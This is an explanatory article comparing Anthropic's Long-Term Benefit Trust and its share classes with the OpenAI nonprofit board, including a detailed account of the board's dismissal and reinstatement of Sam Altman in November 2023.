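# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust compared with the OpenAI nonprofit board that failed in 2023

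## What are the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI board it is compared with?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a body of up to five trustees who choose a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude artificial intelligence (AI) models. The trustees receive no shares in Anthropic and do not sit on its board. Their task is to see that the company weighs the public's interests alongside those of its investors.

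People who discuss the Trust usually compare it with the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and in November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors and staff revolted, Altman returned five days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Both companies had set out to raise very large sums without giving investors final control over a technology that their founders thought could be dangerous. OpenAI's arrangement failed the first time its board used it against the chief executive, so people compare the two to judge whether Anthropic's would survive a similar conflict.

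Anthropic created the first version of the Trust in 2023, while it was a private company. A second, revised version has applied since 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange.

### How companies are normally governed

Stockholders own a corporation but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and supervises the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive hires the managers and staff. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty on behalf of others. In an ordinary company, they owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders.

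When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it listed how this arrangement ties directors to stockholders. Stockholders elect directors, can remove them, and can sue them for breaching their duties. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares, so directors gain when the share price rises. The company's customers and neighbours have none of these powers, however much its decisions affect them.

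A corporation can vary this pattern through its charter (formally the certificate of incorporation), the public document that sets out the classes of shares and how many votes, if any, each class carries. Young technology companies often do this when they raise money in rounds (Series A, Series B and so on), because the investors in a round often want the right to elect their own director. The Trust's power over Anthropic's board comes from a similar special class of stock.

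### OpenAI: a company without voting investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donors gave it $130.5 million, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposing a later restructuring. That was far too little for the computing power its researchers wanted, so in March 2019 OpenAI announced a second entity, a "capped-profit" company that could take money from investors and offer equity to employees (OpenAI, 2019).

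The cap limited first-round investors to 100 times their investment, so a person who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Any return beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles, not a corporate charter in the sense above. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

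The OpenAI nonprofit had no stockholders, so no investor could vote a director in or out. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* The directors owed their fiduciary duties to the nonprofit's mission. Altman presented this as a strength in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, six months before his dismissal, saying the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Investors' contracts entitled them to a share of any profits, but investors had no right to insist that the directors try to make a profit, and OpenAI had warned them in writing that it might never make one.

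Outside the board, the power to enforce the directors' duty lay with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it held its assets. So a few directors whom investors had not chosen and could not remove had full legal authority over the company, including the power to fire its chief executive.

### Anthropic: an ordinary board and an unusual stockholder

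Anthropic kept the parts of an ordinary company that OpenAI had removed: stockholders, some of whom can vote, and a board that answers to them. Time compared the two companies in May 2024 and wrote that Anthropic resembles a traditional company more closely than OpenAI did. Anthropic's founders made two changes to the usual structure.

Anthropic is organised as a public benefit corporation (PBC). The directors of a PBC must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. PBC status legally allows directors to put safety ahead of profit in a particular decision, but does little to force them to.

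The other change was the Trust, the only holder of a class of shares that Anthropic created, called Class T stock. Vox reported in July 2023 that the stock pays no dividends and that the Trust cannot sell it. The stock gives the Trust the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, a number that was to rise in stages from one of five to a majority. Other stockholders elect the rest. Since the listing, the seven co-founders have controlled, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on those seats and on general stockholder matters.

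The Trust is legally a purpose trust. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, such as the children of the person who set them up. A purpose trust exists to achieve an aim, and this one has the same aim as Anthropic. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances profit, the interests of those it affects and its public purpose. Anthropic described the Trust as "a different kind of stockholder". It elects directors, as stockholders ordinarily do, but its trustees have no shares whose price they might want to raise.

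At OpenAI, the people charged with protecting the mission were the board itself, and only the attorneys general stood above them. Anthropic's trustees have less direct control because they choose directors, who then choose the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for its December 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it had filled a majority of the board seats. A few months earlier, Vox had written of the hope that the structure would provide a kind of "kill switch" against dangerous AI. If it does, the trustees cannot use it themselves. They have to find directors who will, and those directors owe duties to the stockholders as well as to the public purpose.

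Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's investors had no comparable formal power.

### Anthropic's reasons for the Trust

Anthropic's 2023 argument starts from externalities, the costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who took no part in it, such as pollution from a factory. A company's customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves to some extent by negotiating prices and terms or refusing to deal, but the general public has no contract to negotiate. On this view, ordinary corporate governance serves the public tolerably well when externalities are small, and less well as they grow.

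Anthropic expected AI to have unprecedentedly large externalities, both good and bad, including national security risks, economic disruption, fundamental threats to humanity and enormous benefits to health. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Time a similar list and added the danger of AI models acting autonomously. Anthropic also argued that the laws and social norms that restrain other industries with large externalities had not caught up with AI.

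In the founders' view, PBC status did not solve the problem, because it allowed directors to consider the public but left stockholders as the only people who could elect, remove or sue them. A director who made a costly decision for the public's sake could act legally and still lose their seat. The Trust was meant to change that incentive by having someone other than stockholders elect some of the directors.

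Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, gave *Time* the example of deciding when to release a model. A company earns more the longer it has the best model on the market, but its safety researchers become more confident in a model the longer they can test it before release. Anthropic wanted a board that would not feel obliged to launch too early. It did not expect the Trust to take part in everyday business or ordinary commercial strategy, where it believed public benefit and profit mostly align. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. This helps explain why, unlike OpenAI, they did not cap returns or deny investors a vote.

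The argument gives a good reason for making directors answer to somebody besides stockholders, but it does not show that this should be a small private group whose first members Anthropic's own board selected. The public, which bears the externalities, has no part in choosing trustees. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, had the same worry but reached a different conclusion. In an article for The Economist that Time quoted, they wrote that self-regulation would prove unenforceable under the pressure of profit and that governments had to play an active role.

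### Which came first

Anthropic created the Trust before the OpenAI crisis, not in response to it, though the Trust became widely known through the crisis.

- March 2019: OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, under the control of the nonprofit's board.
- 2021: Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", the forerunner of the Trust, into the documents for its Series A round. The committee would not elect a director until 2023.
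- 2023: At the close of its Series C round, Anthropic amended its charter and created the Class T stock.
- September 2023: Anthropic announced the Trust and named the first five trustees.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days.
- October 2025: OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its capped-profit company into a PBC.
- November 2026: Anthropic listed on Nasdaq with a revised version of its own structure.

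Anthropic spent the two years after 2021 searching for trustees and having lawyers and academics look for flaws in the plan. Morley and colleagues published their account on 28 October 2023, about three weeks before the OpenAI board dismissed Altman.

The founders' time at OpenAI was probably a motive for creating the Trust, though the evidence for this is mostly retrospective. All seven had worked there, and Amodei wrote most of the OpenAI Charter. They left around the turn of 2021 (Time gives 2021, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* gives 2020). Time reported that the experience made them want to do things differently, and TheWrap reported that they knew the pitfalls of OpenAI's board structure, but both articles appeared after the crisis, when those pitfalls were obvious. Anthropic's 2023 announcement and the lawyers' essay don't mention OpenAI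 and justify the Trust entirely by the effects of AI on the public.

The comparison began the weekend Altman was dismissed, when Anthropic's investors and clients started asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. Amodei later told Time that watching the events made him feel Anthropic's approach was right.

OpenAI has since moved towards Anthropic's corporate form. In May 2025, a few weeks after the open letter, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control while the business became a PBC. In October, Taylor (2025), the board's chair, declared the change complete in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new company and can replace them at any time. It also owned 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, whereas Anthropic's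 Trust has no economic stake. The caps on investors' returns are gone, and all investors hold conventional stock. People who compare the OpenAI board with the Trust mean the earlier board, of November 2023.

"The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an experiment", Anthropic wrote in 2023, adding that it was not yet ready to hold the Trust out as an example for others. It planned to phase in the Trust's powers, and let stockholders change the Trust, so that mistakes could be corrected. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic only sometimes acknowledges that the Trust is an experiment, and mostly cites it as proof that the company can put safety and shared benefits above profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it published for prospective shareholders that October, calls its governance structure "novel" and refers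 readers to risk factors about it, but also presents the Trust as a help in keeping the company to its public purpose. The offering that followed raised $81.3 billion and, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported, valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion.

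## Why did OpenAI's nonprofit board fail in November 2023?

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Much of the public detail about why comes from sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now runs a competing AI company, accused Altman and others of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose to enrich themselves. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the board.

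### Six directors and three empty seats

The nonprofit began 2023 with nine directors. The investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former Republican congressman Will Hurd resigned during the year, and the board had not filled their seats by November. Three of the remaining six directors worked for the company. These were Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were independent and held no equity in OpenAI. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

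OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without notice or a formal meeting. That took four votes on the six-member board, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's.

According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the run of resignations produced that majority. He then shared his concerns with the independent directors, who asked him for screenshots. He opened the resulting 52-page memo by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought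 Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Toner's account fits this. She testified that Sutskever's approach was a starting point for the decision to fire Altman (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

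### The five days

On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman from the board, but expected him to remain an employee. Altman learned of the decision minutes before it took effect. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

The board publicly explained Altman's firing in one paragraph of the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published that day. It said that after a "deliberative review process" it had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors gave no examples, and Fortune (2023) reported that they had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors. Brockman resigned within hours, and several senior researchers followed him.

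Over the weekend Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The talks did not bring Altman back, and the directors appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Two other candidates had reportedly turned the job down. Late on Sunday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

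On Monday about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, and 745 of about 770 staff eventually signed. Sutskever signed too. He wrote that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman's return became public that night and the next morning. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside review of what had happened. Shear, whom the old board had chosen two days earlier, wrote that he was "deeply pleased" with the outcome, according to Fortune.

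### The approach to Anthropic

Anthropic had a small part in the crisis. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Toner told the other directors about it on a board call, and a second call followed with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever said the Anthropic side was excited but raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what they were, and the discussions ended very quickly.

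The witnesses agree that a call took place but not on who wanted a merger. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the approach. Toner publicly called this part of his testimony false. According to the Marketing AI Institute, she wrote that she had not arranged the call and disagreed that the other directors supported a merger. Sutskever confirmed the meeting again at the trial in May 2026, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported. His evidence supports the claim that the directors listened to a proposal, but he is the only witness cited here who says they favoured it.

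### What the review found

In December 2023 OpenAI announced that Taylor and Summers had formed a committee to oversee the review and had chosen two WilmerHale lawyers to conduct it. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their conclusions but not a full report.

According to the summary of WilmerHale's review, a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman led to his dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale thought the announcement of 17 November described the board's reasons accurately. It also found that the directors acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors believed they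 were easing a management problem and did not expect to destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor told reporters that the review found the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his seat.

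The summary of the lawyers' review is strong evidence about procedure, because the former directors have not claimed that they held a full inquiry or warned investors. Sutskever agrees that the process was rushed and attributes this to the board's inexperience "in board matters". The summary is weaker evidence about whether Altman deserved to go, because the two directors who commissioned the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back, and outsiders cannot check the lawyers' reasoning. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" is also narrow, since a board may replace a chief executive even when it is not obliged to.

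### What remains in dispute

The main dispute is over whether Altman was dishonest with the board. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She blamed Altman's behaviour for repeated crises and described a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. Murati, who had supplied most of Sutskever's screenshots, testified that Altman would tell different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

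Altman said under oath that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). He also criticised how the directors handled his removal.

Several witnesses support the charge, but their accounts are not fully independent. Sutskever's memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to her about a colleague's opinion on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before an internal safety body. Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague, and he later admitted that he had not known whether Altman was for or against the safety check. In the memo, he named people the directors might want to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He said that the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though it had not changed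 his mind about the episode.

Sutskever also had money at stake. He valued his holding in OpenAI at about $7 billion in May 2026 and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of Altman carries some extra weight because it does not help a company he partly owns. His criticism of the board's process was more helpful to OpenAI's defence, although WilmerHale reached a similar view.

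Safety is the other point of disagreement. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, whereas WilmerHale concluded that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. Both accounts can be true. The directors acted because they no longer believed what Altman told them, including some of what he said about safety, and apparently not because they thought a particular product was dangerous.

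### Six weaknesses

The events suggest six weaknesses in the board's position, and any other arrangement meant to hold an AI company to its mission can be checked for them.

The board was small, and three of its seats were empty, so four directors were enough to dismiss the chief executive and losing one of them mattered a great deal. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, Sutskever was the only director left who worked at OpenAI. When he changed sides on the Monday after the dismissal, three outsiders were left governing a company where almost all the staff had demanded that they resign. Sutskever testified that he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley very often in 2023, and that neither always attended board meetings in person. A fuller board might have included people who had handled the removal of a chief executive before.

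The directors also depended on the chief executive for information. McCauley had joined in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. Toner testified that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She said she was used to the board not being informed. When the directors came to doubt Altman, they had no staff of their own to investigate, and Sutskever feared what would happen if Altman found out. So they relied on screenshots that one colleague had collected from another. This was a weakness whoever was right about Altman, because directors who cannot check what a chief executive tells them can neither show that he misled them nor clear him.

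The directors had a 52-page memo, but they gave the public only one paragraph to explain why they had dismissed Altman. They may have wanted to protect Murati and other sources, and may have worried about legal action. People who knew nothing of the evidence had to choose between a vague accusation and a chief executive they knew. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Toner gave a fuller public account six months after the dismissal, too late to affect the result.

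Even if the directors had explained their decision well, they could not have stopped others from leaving with Altman. Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, and its offer to Altman gave the staff somewhere to go. Many employees also held shares in OpenAI, and its collapse would have threatened a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. By contrast, three of the four directors who dismissed Altman were independent, held no shares and had nothing to lose financially. The directors had not prepared for the reaction. Sutskever had expected the staff to have no strong feelings either way. According to Reuters, he told the court that he stayed off the internet for most of that weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's employees.

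Investors and staff also had no accepted way to hold the directors to account, and so had little reason to treat their judgement as final. Investors had accepted that the mission came first, but they had no say in what it required. An investor who thought the directors were wrong could complain to an attorney general, who was unlikely to give an answer within a week, or put pressure on the company directly. Employees were in much the same position. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against the mission. He recalled Toner replying that letting it happen would be consistent with the mission. Her reply was a defensible account of a duty owed to humanity rather than to the company, but it left the executives with no shared standard by which to argue with her. Sutskever, who had voted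 with her to remove Altman, thought she was wrong in the circumstances.

Finally, nothing protected the directors' seats. Investors could not remove them, but other directors could, and a rebellion could force them out. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic, which he considered close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records that he discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and that he supported the idea at least once. So the chief executive was taking part in discussions about whether one of the people scrutinising him should keep her seat. During the crisis, the directors' resignations became a condition of a settlement, and no outside body had the standing to refuse it or to choose successors committed to the same task. Rosie Campbell, who worked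 on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience", according to The Mendocino Voice.

### Did the structure fail, or did the directors?

These events can also be read as OpenAI's structure working as its designers intended. The founders wanted a board that could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, and in November 2023 it did. No court reversed the decision and no shareholder vote overrode it. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify as an expert, said that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. In giving that opinion, he assumed that Musk's version of the facts was correct.

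On this reading, the fault lay with the directors rather than the structure. They may have misjudged the case, dismissing Altman over a management quarrel on evidence they had not checked. D'Angelo voted to remove Altman in November, and in March he was among the directors Taylor described as unanimous in supporting Altman. Or the directors may have been right about Altman but handled the dismissal badly. They could have questioned him, hired investigators, warned Microsoft, found a successor who wanted the job, and published their reasons.

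The criticism of their handling is hard to dispute, and that handling probably explains part of the revolt's speed and size, but it does not explain the outcome on its own. Sutskever knew the evidence as well as anybody, and he told the court in 2026 that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal". Yet he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return. He testified that he did so to try to save the company from destruction, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported. He later summed up his priorities by saying that "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", according to ABC7 News. A better explanation from the board would not have changed his mind, because he already accepted the case against Altman and signed because the company might fall apart.

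After Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had a legal majority, with three of the board's four remaining votes. They could have refused to reinstate Altman, but they gave way.

The board's structure also caused some of the poor handling. The directors acted in secret because they believed the chief executive could obstruct an open inquiry, and they skipped checks that would have required help from people who reported to him. The board could have taken more time if it had had its own investigators and secure seats.

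### What follows for a replacement

If the directors were to blame, a designer can leave the board's powers unchanged and instead keep seats filled, recruit directors with experience of large organisations, and require an inquiry and a hearing before a dismissal. OpenAI mostly took this approach in March 2024, when it added three directors with senior corporate or nonprofit experience, adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees. The hotline also addresses the board's dependence on the chief executive by letting staff raise concerns without going through him.

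A designer who blames the structure has to change who holds power over whom. Investors would need a formal way to object, so that an unpopular decision did not lead straight to a revolt. Someone other than the chief executive's colleagues would have to choose the directors and protect their seats. Directors would need a right to information that did not depend on the chief executive's goodwill. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring moved partly in this direction.

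These remedies have drawbacks. According to Sutskever's testimony, he could not act while the board was full because too many of its members were friendly to Altman. The resignations that weakened the board also made a majority against Altman possible. Filling the empty seats would have guarded against a hasty dismissal, but it might also have prevented a justified one. Warning investors would have given them time to organise, and formal recourse would have given them a way to overrule the directors.

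Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was structuring the Trust, told TheWrap that "Stability is a key" and that the founders did not want their company to fall apart. A company can get that stability by making sure it can survive the dismissal of its chief executive, or by making a dismissal so unlikely that its ability to survive one is never tested. The second approach would leave little check on the chief executive.

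## How many of Anthropic's directors does the Trust choose?

OpenAI's experience suggested that somebody other than the chief executive's colleagues should choose a company's directors. At Anthropic, the Trust chooses some of them. It could fill one of five seats in 2023 and three of five by November 2024. Since the listing, it has had a say over four of seven. But according to the most detailed press account, it needs a board committee's consent to fill one of those four, and the founders will probably control that committee. That leaves three seats the Trust can fill on its own, one short of a majority.

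### From one seat to three

Under the 2023 design, Anthropic's board had five seats. Morley and colleagues explained that the Trust would elect one director at first, then two, then three, gaining each extra seat after a set time or when the company reached a fundraising milestone. Anthropic promised in its September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years in any event. Under the charter, the Trust would gain its third seat on 24 May 2027 or, if sooner, eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total.

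Time reviewed the incorporation documents in May 2024, when the Trust could elect only one director, and reported that the number would rise to two in July and three in November. Anthropic had already passed the fundraising milestones for these increases, having raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google. The November increase was due after an eight-month wait, which implies that the board recorded the $6 billion total around March 2024.

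*Time* asked whether Anthropic could withstand pressure from investors of that size. Under the phase-in, their money also gave the Trust its majority two and a half years early. Without the fixed date, the Trust might have waited indefinitely for its seats if Anthropic had raised little.

Anthropic reserved one of the other seats for a director elected by investors in the Series C and later rounds, so that investors would always be represented on the board. Microsoft had no representative on OpenAI's board in 2023.

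Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority only in April 2026, about seventeen months after the phase-in ended, according to Anthropic's announcement of the latest appointment. The board had also grown. Anthropic had listed six directors after the previous appointment, so the new director made seven, and the Trust needed to have chosen four for a majority instead of three.

### Why Anthropic started slowly

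Anthropic wanted a gradual start partly so that it could correct an experimental design. In its 2023 announcement, it also offered the hypothesis that companies often work best with simple governance and few parties to satisfy when they are young, but need more checks as they mature and have larger effects on outsiders. In keeping with both reasons, the stockholder majority needed to override the trustees rose as the trustees' powers grew.

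The drawback was that the Trust had very little power in its first year. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's trustees could elect one of the company's five directors but had not yet done so. The first director they elected joined the board in May 2024. During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. He was right, if only because the Trust had no director on the board to vote for a dismissal.

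### Five classes of shares

Anthropic rewrote its share structure for the listing. The cover page of its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes five classes of common stock. Some give holders a claim on the company's value, and others exist only to distribute votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General stockholder matters, at one vote per share; 49.9% of the total | Yes |
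| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F (the founder share) | Founder LLC, for the seven co-founders | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the total | None |
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of Class T directors | None |
| E (the employee voting shares) | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

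General stockholder matters include the election of every director who is not a Class T director. The 50.1% in the table and the Trust's majority of seats therefore concern different votes and should not be added, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Together, the Trust and Founder LLC can elect the whole board.

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest corporate backers, have no say over who sits on the board because they hold Class N stock. Each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, who then gets votes the seller didn't have. Anthropic's charitable fund also holds Class N stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon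 Musk*, put its holding at 846.8 million shares, or roughly 5% of Anthropic.

In 2023 the Trust held several shares with a very small financial claim, according to Morley and colleagues. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic merged every thousand Class T shares into one, which left the Trust with a single share. Lichtenberg noted that this share has no expiry date.

### The founder share

The seven co-founders hold roughly equal stakes in Anthropic. According to prospectus figures reported by Financial Express, each had between 241 and 246 million Class A shares at the end of September 2026, counting some stock options and other awards. Together that is about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly a tenth of the company if 846.8 million shares are 5% of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* linked the even split to the plan for extra votes, since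 each founder's modest stake would otherwise have given them a limited voice among public shareholders.

The founder share turns that tenth into a majority. It always carries 50.1% of the total votes, or about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the founder share would gain about 1.004 billion votes, so selling more stock to the public cannot dilute it. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which count within the other 49.9%.

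Special voting stock for founders is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cited figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is unusual because no single person controls it. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reported that each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and any four of the seven can decide how to cast the founder share's votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of three co-founders to direct those votes.

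If the founders cannot reach a majority, Founder LLC must split the founder share's votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. For example, if six founders remained and split three to three over a candidate for director whom Class A holders favoured by 70% to 30%, the founder share's votes would also split 70–30, and the candidate would win. A lasting disagreement among the founders is therefore the main way public shareholders could decide an election while the founder share exists.

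Founders can keep this power while giving up most of their wealth. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg reported that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the founder share. According to The Straits Times, founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they sell too many shares, leave the company or are removed "for cause" by the other founders.

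### The seven seats

According to most reports, the Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. In September The Straits Times ran a Reuters story, drawing on a draft of the prospectus, which reported that Class A stock and the founder share would elect three directors and the Trust "the remaining four". The three were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board; and a director the company had not yet named. On the day of the listing, The Tech Portal also reported that the Trust's share elects four directors.

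La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story from the month of the listing, gives a more complicated division:

- The Trust alone elects three directors.
- Other stockholders elect another three. Founder LLC has 50.1% of the vote, so the founders can decide all three elections.
- The Trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders expect to control this committee.

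The wording on the prospectus's cover fits both versions. Anthropic wrote there that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who together hold a majority of the authorised seats. Four Class T directors are a majority of seven. The word "generally" leaves room for an exception, such as a consent rule for one seat, although the cover does not mention one.

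The Associated Press, citing Anthropic's filing, is the only one of these outlets to describe the consent rule. The rule is probably right, though less certain than the total of four. A short news report could easily simplify "three, and a fourth with consent" to "four", but a reporter is unlikely to invent a committee's veto. A change between drafts is a less likely explanation for the difference, because the simpler count appeared both before and after the Associated Press story.

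| | At the start, 2023 | From November 2024 | Since the listing, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on the board | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Seats needed for a majority | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Seats the Trust can fill alone | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Seats the Trust can fill with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Seats other stockholders fill | 4 | 2 | 3, with 50.1% of the vote held by Founder LLC |

The columns for 2023 and 2024 show how many seats the Trust had the right to fill under the original five-seat plan, not how many it had filled.

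### The nominating committee

A nominating committee is a group of directors that proposes candidates for the board. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors, who neither work for the company nor have close ties to it, to choose the candidates, so that executives do not pick their own supervisors. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or organisation holds more than half the votes for electing directors. That holder can elect whomever it likes, so an independent committee would add little protection.

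Reuters reported, in a story carried by KSL, that the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, and that Anthropic is using the exemption for such companies to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. Anthropic did not use the exemption more widely. Financial Express reported that most of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees.

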